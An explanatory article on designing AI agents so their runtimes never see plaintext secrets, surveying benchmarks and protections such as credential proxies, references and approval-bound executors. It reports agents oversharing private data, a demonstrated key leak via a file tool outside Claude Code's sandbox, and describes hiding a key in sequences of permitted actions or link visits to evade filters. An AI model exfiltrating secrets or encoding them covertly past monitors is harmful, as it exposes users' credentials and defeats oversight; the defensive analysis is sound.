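# Plaintext confinement: keeping sensitive data out of untrusted AI agent runtimes

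## Why an agent's runtime is not trusted with secrets

Plaintext confinement is a way of building AI agents in which the software that runs the language model never receives sensitive values in a form it can read. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks, such as answering email, changing code or paying bills, by using other programs as tools. This work involves passwords, account numbers, contracts and medical records. In plaintext confinement, the designers keep those values in separate components that they trust, and the agent works with stand-ins. The word "plaintext" comes from cryptography, where it means a message before encryption. In this field it means any sensitive value that its holder can read and use.

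Agents constantly read text that other people wrote, and some of that text can take over their behaviour. No known training method fully prevents this. A hijacked agent can pass on anything it has read, so plaintext confinement limits the damage by restricting what the agent reads.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. A surrounding program, called the harness, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats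 until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model's input must fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. Codex does not rely on the model's servers to store earlier calls, so the harness resends the history with each call, and each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A document a tool fetched in the third round is still in the prompt in the thirtieth. When the history is about to exceed the window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, but this step is not guaranteed to remove sensitive details.

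A sandbox is a walled-off environment where the agent can run code and edit files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines a session log as an append-only record of everything that happened. The runtime consists of the model and the harness, memory and sandbox that turn its output into action.

### An invoice in an unprotected agent

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a design for protecting agents, gives the example of an agent that reads an invoice and emails it to the person who has to approve the payment. Without protection, the harness calls a tool that returns the full text of the invoice, then puts that text into the context window. The model reads it and writes a request to send it to the approver, and the harness sends the email.

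The job is now done, and depending on how the agent works, copies of the invoice text may sit in all of these places:

- the context window, and every later prompt that the harness sends to the model's servers, which often belong to another company;
- the session log;
- the agent's long-term memory, if the harness saves notes for future sessions;
- files and scripts in the sandbox that the model wrote while handling the document;
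- the tool call that sent the email, and the error message if the call failed;
- messages to other agents, if the agent handed over part of the work;
- the final answer to the employee who asked for all this.

The task required only the copy in the approver's inbox. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe the same copying of API keys, which are strings of characters that give a program access to an online service. A user who pastes a key into a chat may leave duplicates in the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Engineers built those systems to retain and retrieve information, so they are poor places for a secret. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI and evaluate their own company's product, so their test results call for some caution, but the point about duplicates follows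 from how agents work rather than from the tests.

### Prompt injection

Stray copies would matter less if the agent reliably did what its user wanted. Prompt injection is the main reason it may not. The model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence inside a document can work as a command. Suppose the sender of the invoice has added a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The employee can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the invoice and may follow it.

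Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call this exposure structural because an agent must read webpages, documents and email to be useful, and it also has tools to act on what it reads. Malicious text that could spoil an answer from a chatbot without tools can lead an agent to retrieve a secret or transfer data without authorization.

Microsoft (2026) documented a coding agent disclosing a credential, a secret that grants access. The company's security researchers examined an add-on that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside software projects on the hosting site GitHub. The add-on can start the agent when somebody, including a stranger on a public project, files a bug report or proposes a change. The machine that ran the agent also held an API key. To protect credentials, Anthropic ran the agent's commands in a sandbox with the credentials removed, but the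 tool for reading files ran outside that sandbox. In a laboratory test, the researchers planted instructions in the kind of text that arrives through bug reports, and the agent read the key and disclosed it. Neither the model's safety training nor GitHub's automatic scanner for leaked keys stopped the disclosure.

Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on May 5. The attack was a demonstration by researchers, though they had begun their work after seeing injection attempts in public projects. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* covered a similar attack on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic's fix closed the route the researchers had found by stopping the file-reading tool from opening certain system files, but keeping the key off that machine would have left nothing to find by any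 route.

### Assuming that the whole runtime is hostile

Designs differ in how much of the agent they distrust. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) trusts the harness, the tools' own code and the user, but assumes that an attacker may compromise the model while it processes what the tools return. Ma and Schmid test their design against prompt injection and against the harsher case of a runtime entirely under the attacker's control. Such a runtime can invent requests, change the recipient of an email, reuse an old approval or mix up two users' sessions. *Parallax* (2026) also treats the whole agent process as untrusted, since an attack may arrive through a poisoned memory or build up slowly over a long conversation.

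This is a deliberate worst case, not a claim that most agents are hijacked most of the time. One reason to adopt it is that the model's own defences, although good, sometimes fail. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, as of May 2026, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, the rate rose to between 5 and 6%. Newer models may do better, but an attacker who can send any number of invoices needs only one to work.

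A guarantee that assumes the agent is fully compromised also remains valid when the model changes. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) requires protection to hold even when the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, so the guarantee does not depend on how hard the model is to hijack. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who can fall for a phishing email. An operating system should stay secure whatever its users click on, and an agent's protections should likewise hold whatever an attacker gets the model to do. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its hosted agents. An early version ran code that Claude had written in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to inspect its own environment. The engineers moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach rather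 than only limiting what the credentials could do. They judged that relying on limited credentials would be a bet on what Claude could not do with them, and Claude kept getting more capable.

The runtime around the model is also suspect, because it has bugs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 446 published security advisories about the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. The paper describes the runtime as a chain of components that build the prompt, parse the model's reply, dispatch tool calls, write to memory and check permissions. Each component runs with the same privileges as the whole runtime, so nothing inside it contains a fault in any one of them. If the model refuses a dangerous request but the parser loses the refusal, the refusal has no effect. Trusting the runtime but not the model, as *Agent-Sentry*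 does, is a reasonable simplification for studying injection, but a weaker basis for deciding where to keep a password.

Finally, treating the runtime as untrusted protects against accidents and misuse as well as break-ins. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The instructions came from the legitimate user, so a filter looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents them from leaking from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected path to its goal.

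### Credentials and content

The case for withholding credentials is simpler than for most other sensitive data, because the agent gains nothing by knowing them. An agent that files a report on a company's server needs the server to accept its request, but knowing the password does not help it plan the task. A designer can therefore keep the credential out of the runtime and have a trusted service, called a credential proxy, add it to the outgoing request. In the system that Kenney and colleagues describe, the agent only names the connection it wants to use.

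Content is harder to keep from the runtime, because the agent may need some of it to do its job. An agent that books follow-up appointments may have to know that a patient's diagnosis calls for a cardiologist, and one that routes invoices may have to know whether the amount exceeds somebody's approval limit. A runtime that sees none of the document cannot do these jobs, but one that sees all of it exposes the whole document if it is hijacked. Ma and Schmid instead give the runtime a short summary, which in their example contains the vendor, the amount and the due date. Security researchers call this deliberate release of selected information declassification. Under the assumption that the runtime is hostile, the attacker has everything in the summary.

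The boundary between credentials and content can fall within a single document, and it depends on the task. The bank account number on the invoice is like a credential when the agent only forwards the file, but it becomes content when the employee asks whether the vendor has changed banks since last month.

### Older ideas behind the design

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem on the shared machines of the early 1970s. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service could leak the data to its owner and the customer would generally notice nothing, whereas a wrong result would at least leave faulty output as evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem and listed ways a program could get data out. It could remember the data until its owner called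 it, write a file, send a message, or encode information in its bill. It could also vary how heavily it loaded the machine, so that another program could read the changes in performance as a signal. Lampson called a path like this last one, which nobody intended for communication, a "covert channel".

An agent's runtime is much like the service in Lampson's confinement problem, and an attacker who takes it over by prompt injection is like the service's owner. Lampson's remedies suit agents badly because they require a confined program to keep no memory between calls and to call only programs that are trusted or also confined. Agents often keep memory by design, and most of their work consists of calling other programs.

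*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Plaintext confinement instead keeps the sensitive data out of the borrowed program, which here is the agent's runtime.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing protection, two of which the agent literature relies on. Least privilege means that each program should run with no more access than its job requires. Their example is the military's "need-to-know" rule, which applies directly to an agent that forwards an invoice without needing the bank details. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Mediation was incomplete in the GitHub case, where Anthropic had guarded the path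 through commands but the key leaked through file reads. Saltzer and Schroeder were less hopeful about controlling information after a program has received it, which they called putting strings on information. The few systems they found that tried this had incomplete mechanisms.

### The trusted parts

If the runtime deserves no trust, other components have to do the work that requires it. Ma and Schmid divide that work among four:

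- The gateway stands between the tools and the runtime, and replaces sensitive values in tool results with references, which are unguessable names for the stored values.
- The data store keeps the values themselves, outside the runtime's memory.
- The policy engine compares each external action that the runtime proposes with the configured rules, and allows or denies it.
- The executor, which alone can carry out external actions such as sending an email, verifies the approval and only then puts the real values back in place of the references.

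In the invoice example, the runtime requests an email to the approver with a reference in place of the invoice, and the executor attaches the real document.

The design depends on these four parts. Ma and Schmid assume complete mediation of sensitive reads and external actions, and they state that the protection fails if an attacker takes over the gateway or the executor. These parts are better candidates for trust than the runtime because they can be small and follow fixed rules. The gateway in *SecureClaw*, for instance, writes its summaries without calling a language model, so there is no model at that step for a hidden line in an invoice to manipulate. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended small and simple mechanisms because people can inspect them line by line, but someone still has to do the inspection. When Anthropic reviewed its own containment failures, it found that the established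 isolation software had worked and that a proxy built by its own engineers had failed.

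## What happens after a runtime has read a secret

Without a gateway, the invoice enters the context window as ordinary text. Nothing marks the bank details as more sensitive than the vendor's name, and the model can use any of it in whatever it writes next. Even if nobody has hijacked the agent, who receives the details depends on the model's judgment about what each recipient needs. In tests on thousands of simulated office tasks, agents often passed on far more than the task required.

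### How one copy becomes several

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents sent to simulated business systems and compared it with what each system needed. In one case, which involved no attacker, an agent built on GPT-5.5 successfully took a hospital outpatient through registration, payment, medication pickup, a notification and a handoff to another team. Registration needed the symptom and payment needed the last digits of the card, but the handoff needed only the status, the priority and the next steps. The agent respected these limits early on, but later wrote the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and card digits into an administrative summary and the team handoff.

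This kind of copying often happens when an agent turns one document into another. In tests by Hu and colleagues, 97% of the steps that turned a record into a support ticket introduced or spread a disclosure that the recipient did not need. After a first leak at such a step, unneeded facts still appeared almost three steps later on average. Restricting the structured fields that a tool accepts does not solve the problem, because agents put the same facts into free-text boxes. More than 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes that agents wrote contained at least one fact that the receiving tool should not have had.

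Agents leak more in longer conversations with each other. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in dialogues between two agents. Leakage rose as much as threefold when the dialogues went from one turn to six. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, notes that memory and messages between agents both store sensitive data and pass it on. Facts that reveal little separately can also become revealing when several agents combine them.

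### AgentLeak's seven channels

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) sorts these routes into seven channels, or paths by which data leaves one part of an agent system. It measures three at full scale and two more on a sample of 100 scenarios per model.

| Channel | What it carries | Share of runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The final answer to the user | 27.2% |
| C2 | Messages between agents | 68.8% |
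| C3 | Arguments that agents send to tools | 62% to 86%, depending on the model (sample) |
| C4 | Data that tools return | No large-scale figure |
| C5 | Shared or persistent memory | 46.7% |
| C6 | Logs | Higher than C3 (sample) |
| C7 | Files and stored records | No large-scale figure |

The formal definition of a leak starts from V, the set of sensitive fields in a scenario, and A, the smaller set that the task requires. A leak occurs when

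sim(v, content(C)) > τ for some field v in V but not in A, and some channel C.

Here sim scores how closely the channel's content matches the field in meaning, so a paraphrase counts. The researchers set the threshold, τ, at 0.72. The median scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires three of them. A small language model does most of the scoring. In tests, it falsely flagged 4.8% of clean passages and missed 7.4% of leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because of the misses, although false alarms raise the measured rates.

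The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, split evenly among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and half of them involve no attacker. The researchers ran each scenario on five models of the GPT-4o generation: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large. This produced 4,979 usable traces, each recording the same task done twice, once by a single agent and once by a coordinator that delegates work to a second agent.

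The single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final answers, and the pairs in 27.2%. But when the researchers also counted messages and memory, the pairs leaked somewhere in 68.9% of traces. Part of that rise comes from checking more places, since the researchers counted only the final answer for single agents. A more useful figure is that the pairs leaked in a message or in memory, but not in the final answer, in 41.7% of traces. An audit of final answers would therefore have missed about 60% of the traces in which a pair leaked. The paper gives the share of missed violations as 41.7%, but that is a share of all traces.

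Attacks made little difference to these rates. Messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attacker and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. The choice of model mattered more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its final answers and 28.1% of its messages, compared with 17.2% and 76.8% for GPT-4o. The set-up also matters. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs had leaks.

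### Whether internal sharing is a leak

El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem odd to call it a leak when one agent mentions a diagnosis to another agent working for the same hospital. They distinguish between sharing more than the task requires, the extra risk this creates, and data actually reaching someone unauthorized. Their benchmark measures oversharing and the conditions for that extra risk, and they do not claim that every case is a breach. They argue that oversharing still matters because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation call for limits on internal use of personal data, and because a compromised agent or a carelessly kept log could expose any extra copy. They accept that an organization that fully trusts its agents and secures its logs may decide to tolerate the sharing.

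The objection is a good reason not to read 68.9% as a breach rate. It is weaker if the runtime may be hostile, because then the organization cannot fully trust its agents. In that case, AgentLeak's definition is if anything too lenient, because it does not count a value that only sits in an agent's context window, even though a hijacked runtime has the value as soon as it reads it. The rates are more useful as a measure of how widely a value spreads afterwards, and so how much there would be to clean up.

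### Results for 2026 models

The models AgentLeak tested are now well behind the best available. Oversharing is still common in tests of newer models, but those tests use different tasks, so the results can't be combined into a trend.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks in applications such as email, calendars and Slack. It counted a leak only when a protected fact reached an outside recipient who should not have it, which avoids the objection to AgentLeak. In one task, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra had to update a hiring manager on a job candidate and included a sensitive background-check record. Leak rates in a single run ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers ran every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage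 points.

These rates are high partly because the researchers worded the tasks to tempt agents into oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between types of data are more informative. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences, so they seem to protect data that looks secret and to be careless with the rest.

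Memory is a particular weak point when several people share a system. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace scenarios, each specifying which facts the task needs and which users may know them. To examine the effect of memory, the researchers gave each user a GPT-5.6 Sol agent, then added both private and shared memory. The agents became better at gathering the facts they needed and included fewer inappropriate facts in their messages. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent or memory rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. The agents exchanged fewer messages because they could look things up in memory, and the violations shifted to memory as well.

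Gupta and colleagues also found that a detail's relevance to the task causes more leaks than its sensitivity does. A single agent almost never repeated personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it repeated 35.7% of the private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason why a colleague is unavailable at ten o'clock. An invoice's bank details resemble the second kind because they sit next to information the agent needs.

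### Reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often treat this reasoning trace as private, but a harness may log it, and it is another copy of whatever the model has read. For this reason, logs leaked more often than tool arguments in AgentLeak's sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, put unneeded sensitive data into tool arguments in 74% of scenarios and into logs in 85%.

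In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight reasoning models a user's profile and asked whether they should share a particular item, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. The researchers told the models to write placeholders instead of real values while reasoning. Most models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or less, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, in about 5%. Real private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. In most of the leaking traces that the researchers examined by hand, the model had recalled the value it was being asked about.

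Text from the reasoning spilled into the answer in 5.6% of cases on average. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give the user's age, then kept reasoning in the answer and stated it. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), answers revealed less, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by 12 percentage points. They also tried replacing private data in the trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. This made the answers slightly more private, but the models shared 8 percentage points fewer of the items they should have shared.

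Commercial models have also exposed secrets through their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did so in the reasoning summaries that Google's service returned. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) compares four models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered leakage in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some traces leaked a sensitive conclusion that the answer left out. These experiments all date from 2025, and newer models may behave better, but a trace that contains a secret still needs the same protection as the document the secret came from.

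### Why filtering the output cannot restore secrecy

One approach is to let the runtime read everything and use an output filter to block or redact sensitive data. The filter can work well at the point where it is installed. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, a filter on final answers cut leakage in those answers from 48% to 1%. Leakage through messages and memory stayed at 31% because the filter did not check those channels.

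Filtering every channel would close that gap, but a filter also has to recognize the secret. Searching for exact marker strings found only 8% of the leaks in AgentLeak's test passages, and adding patterns for things like card numbers raised this to 18%. Most of the missed leaks were paraphrases, such as saying that a balance exceeds $50,000 instead of giving the exact figure. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) had already shown the same weakness in a filter that stops a model from repeating its training text word for word. The model could still leak the training data in altered form.

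Those models were not trying to get past a filter. Using another language model as the filter catches many paraphrases, which improves protection against careless agents. But a hostile runtime can keep changing the secret's form until the filter no longer detects it. Ma and Schmid conclude that once unrestricted plaintext has entered such a runtime, later checks cannot prevent the runtime from re-encoding it into another channel.

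*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that even a filter that recognizes every forbidden output can fail, because people can combine permissible outputs into a string it was meant to block. Judging each output separately therefore cannot guarantee that the string stays hidden. According to the paper, censorship may be possible in some settings, but only with restrictions that make the model much less useful.

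### Counting the information in permitted choices

Even a filter that allows only a few fixed actions lets some information through. If a runtime can choose freely among four permitted actions, each choice can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers identify one option out of four. Two choices allow 4 × 4 = 16 sequences, or 4 bits. Sixty-four choices allow 4⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ sequences, one for each possible 128-bit key.

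Each key could therefore correspond to its own sequence of permitted actions. An observer who knew the mapping and saw the sequence could work out the key, even though no single action contained any part of it in readable form. A filter that checked the actions one by one would let them all through. Anything a program can vary and someone else can observe can carry information, as in Lampson's 1973 example of a program that encodes data in its bill.

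The count is an upper limit because it assumes that the runtime chooses freely and that the observer sees every choice correctly. If the task or a fixed rule dictates the next action, that action reveals nothing about the secret. Reducing the number of free choices therefore helps, but how much depends on the secret. Ten choices among four actions reveal at most 20 bits of a random 128-bit key, and guessing the other 108 is not feasible. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so seven such choices can identify it. Whether a patient has a particular disease is a single bit, so one choice can reveal it.

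### Remedies after exposure

The best remedy for a leaked credential is to revoke it and issue a new one. Many access tokens work for whoever holds them, so someone who steals one can still use it after the agent's session ends, unless it has been revoked. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, advised affected users to replace their credentials in June 2024 after it detected unauthorized access to stored secrets. Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure did not establish that the intruders had taken every secret, but it makes sense to replace credentials that may have leaked without waiting for that proof.

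Revoking a credential prevents further use of it, but does not bring back data that somebody has already downloaded with it or reverse a payment. Somebody also has to notice the exposure first, and Kenney and colleagues cite research that found many secrets in public code still valid long after their owners had published them. They recommend recording each credential's owner, permissions, expiry date and replacement procedure, and testing revocation before an emergency. The new credential has to stay out of the runtime, or the next hijacking will expose it as well.

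Deleting the context removes only one copy of the secret. A model does not learn from a conversation while it is running, so if the harness drops the invoice from the history, the next call to the model no longer includes it. But the agent may have saved a note in memory or written the details into a ticket, where a later session can read them. Cleanup has to cover all seven channels, including systems that belong to other companies, and searching for the exact value will miss paraphrases. A trusted component also has to do the deletion, since a hostile runtime could keep a copy and report that it had deleted the data.

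Ending the session stops the runtime from making further choices, which limits what it can still send. This is worth doing immediately if an agent seems to be hijacked. However, it does not affect what has already been sent or erase persistent memory, so restarting an agent with the same memory may give the secret to a new runtime.

The remaining option is to keep the agent running but restrict its later outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that removed unneeded sensitive fields from messages and memory. It cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, Gupta and colleagues tested two systems that filter what a single agent passes on. Both reduced the share of inappropriate facts from about 25% to 6%, but the agent then delivered only 75% to 78% of the facts the task needed, down from 97%. Such restrictions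 help keep a non-hostile agent from oversharing. They can also reduce how much information a hostile agent leaks, which, based on the bit count, may protect a long key but not a short fact.

The consequences of a leak depend on what was leaked. A company can replace an API key in minutes. A vendor can open a new bank account, but must then tell all its customers. The terms of a planned merger stop being secret when the companies announce it, so a leak does its damage before then. A diagnosis cannot be replaced and may stay sensitive for the rest of the patient's life. The hospital can delete its stray copies and warn the patient, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

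## Why checking outgoing actions does not replace confinement

Because a disclosure is hard to undo, many protections try to stop an agent just before it acts. A "sink" is an interface where an action takes effect outside the agent, such as one that sends an email or starts a payment. Sink-side control means checking or authorizing actions at the sink, whatever the runtime has already read. Under this control, an agent may read a whole invoice but needs permission to send it anywhere. Such checks can be very effective against unauthorized actions, but they do nothing about the copies of the invoice that the runtime has already made.

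### Checks in use today

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink. Sources are hard to recognize because a good injection reads like ordinary office correspondence. In testing, ChatGPT fell for one such email half the time. The email discussed a restructuring and asked the reader to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. A proposed action is easier to judge because it has a definite recipient, amount or address. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues that every tool call needs its own authorization decision, because a valid credential does not show that the right person authorized that particular action for that task.

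Companies already offer such checks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts each request an agent makes to a tool and allows or denies it under rules kept outside the agent's code.

OpenAI has a narrower check for web links. An attacker may trick an agent into opening a web address with the user's private details added to the end, then read those details in the server's log. A list of trusted sites doesn't solve this, because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning.

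This stops the obvious attack, but a hostile runtime could still send information by choosing among permitted addresses. Suppose an attacker publishes 16 pages and waits for the crawler to record them. Each visit can then carry 4 bits, so 32 visits could carry a 128-bit key unless another safeguard detects the pattern. OpenAI's optional *Lockdown Mode* reduces this kind of risk by limiting outbound requests more broadly, but it also removes some useful features.

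### The PREVIEW-COMMIT protocol

Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw has a stricter form of sink-side control, which they call PREVIEW-COMMIT. It ties each approval to one exact request. For the invoice, the steps are:

1. The runtime proposes an email to the approver, with a reference in place of the invoice.
2. The gateway adds facts that the runtime might lie about, such as which user is logged in and which session this is. The full request also specifies the recipient, the channel and the version of the invoice.
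3. The gateway serializes the request, which means writing all its fields in a fixed order and format. It then computes a keyed digest, a short fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can produce. The runtime does not have the key.
4. The policy engine compares the complete request with its rules and returns a decision bound to that digest. A second secret key protects the decision against forgery.
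5. The executor recomputes the digest from the request it is about to carry out. It checks that the approval is genuine, matches the digest, is recent and has not already served for another action. If the action needs the user's confirmation, that confirmation must belong to the same request.
6. If every check succeeds, the executor replaces the reference with the real invoice and sends the email.

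In symbols, the digest is

h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)),

where ρ is the request, Canon(ρ) is its serialized form, k is the secret key and HMAC-SHA256 is a standard method for computing keyed digests. In practice, any change to the serialized request produces a different digest.

Suppose the hidden line in the invoice takes effect after the policy engine has approved the email. The runtime changes the recipient to an outside address and submits the old approval. The executor serializes the changed request, gets a digest that doesn't match the approval, and sends nothing. The runtime can't compute a valid digest itself, and if it requests a new approval, the policy engine checks the outside address. The refusal may include a safe suggestion, such as saving a draft and asking the user.

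Payment law uses the same idea. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a set of rules tied to an EU payments directive, requires an authentication code to be specific to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code.

The invoice could also change between approval and sending, even if the request stays the same. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies it in agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks. Combining three countermeasures, including monitoring files for changes, reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in agent runs only from 12% to 8%. SecureClaw includes the invoice's version in the approved request, so an approval for one version does not cover another.

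### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Ma and Schmid prove a guarantee for this protocol, which they call Theorem 1. Even a fully hostile runtime cannot get the executor to carry out an external action unless the policy engine approved exactly that request, and it cannot use the same approval twice. The attacker may submit many requests and adapt each one to earlier answers. The theorem bounds the probability of success:

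Pr[attack succeeds] ≤ P(forgery) + P(collision)

P(forgery) is the attacker's chance of forging an approval without the key, and P(collision) is the chance that two different requests have the same digest. Both are negligible with standard cryptography.

The theorem's other assumptions concern engineering, and a real installation is more likely to break those:

- The gateway and the executor serialize requests in the same way.
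- The serialized request includes every detail that can change the outcome.
- The executor is the only route to every sink.
- The executor rejects expired approvals, which requires reasonably accurate clocks.
- Its record of used approvals survives a crash and works when two requests arrive at once.

For instance, the serialization might leave out an email tool's BCC field. The runtime could then add an outside recipient after approval without changing the digest, and the executor would send the email even though the cryptography had worked correctly.

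Theorem 1 also does not show that the policy's decision was good. If the rules let the agent pay any registered vendor, a hijacked agent can get approval to pay the wrong one.

Judging the text of a message is harder still. In one test in *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of how well groups of agents respect a user's restrictions, the user asked for an audit of customer-support tickets that exposed sensitive data. Three agents called a tool that notifies an outside party. One sent only a draft's identifier, but the other two included findings in the message, such as which customers had which kinds of sensitive data. The user's restrictions also ruled out the call, but the benchmark treats the two failures separately because a permitted call can still have prohibited contents. PREVIEW-COMMIT prevents changes to the message after approval, but the policy engine still has to decide whether the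 original wording reveals too much. A paraphrase can get past that check just as it can get past an output filter.

### What each control stops and misses

The two controls fail in different places, as a hijacked agent in the invoice example would find:

| What the agent attempts | With only an action check | With only references |
|---|---|---|
| Email the invoice to an outsider | Blocked if the policy forbids that recipient | The executor attaches the real invoice and sends it |
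| Copy the bank details to another agent | Succeeds | The agent has only a reference and a summary to copy |
| Encode the bank details in its choice of permitted actions | Can succeed | The agent has no bank details to encode |
| Raise the amount of a payment | Blocked if the approval covered a lower amount | Succeeds |

Blocking an email does not delete a note the agent has already saved in memory or retract a message it has already sent to a colleague's agent. That second agent may have permission to write to people the first agent could not contact.

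References have the opposite weakness, because an agent can request a payment from an account without knowing its number. The executor fills the number in. Ma and Schmid tested four unauthorized payments: one raised the amount from $100 to $10,000, one redirected the money, one used a forged approval, and one repeated an earlier payment. The executor blocked all four when the action check was on and let all four through when it was off.

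The first row of the table shows that references also need a check at the sink to keep data secret from outsiders. If the executor resolved any reference for any recipient, it would deliver the hidden document to an attacker who had been unable to read it. SecureClaw provides this check by attaching a list of permitted destinations to each reference.

A designer could also treat messages between agents and writes to memory as sinks and check them. This would help, but each check would still have to recognize the secret in any wording. If several agents run inside the same hostile runtime, their messages might also never reach a checkpoint. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that checks both requests to tools and the data that tools return, but states that the design does not secure messages between agents.

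### Checks that track what an agent has read

A stronger objection is that a check at the sink can take account of what the agent has read without having to recognize it in the output. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, attach a label to everything that enters the agent's context. The label consists of R, the set of people who may receive the information, and t, a level of trust. When the agent combines two pieces of information, the labels combine as

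(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people permitted to receive both may receive the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. If the invoice may go to the employee and the approver, an agent that has read it may send its output only to those two. An email to an outsider fails the check even if the agent paraphrases the invoice.

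Kravchenko and colleagues apply the check to the label that a call would produce, because some tools read and send data in a single step. One of their test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A check based only on what the agent had read before the call would have allowed this. In 1,320 test episodes with the protection on, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks.

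This answers much of the case against sink-side control, but the set of permitted recipients can only shrink. An agent that reads one confidential document may therefore be unable to write to any vendor for the rest of the session. Kravchenko and colleagues offer several ways around this. An authorized person or rule can approve one exact call without loosening the label for later calls. Or a disposable copy of the agent can read the document and return only an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. The main agent never sees the document, so this is a form of confinement.

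Labels also work only where a trusted component can observe how data flows. Kravchenko and colleagues assume that the monitor around the untrusted model can be trusted, and they exclude signals sent through timing. If an attacker controls the harness and can pass data between agents without the monitor observing it, the labels will be wrong. The monitor therefore has to run outside the runtime and cover every read, which is much of the work that confinement requires.

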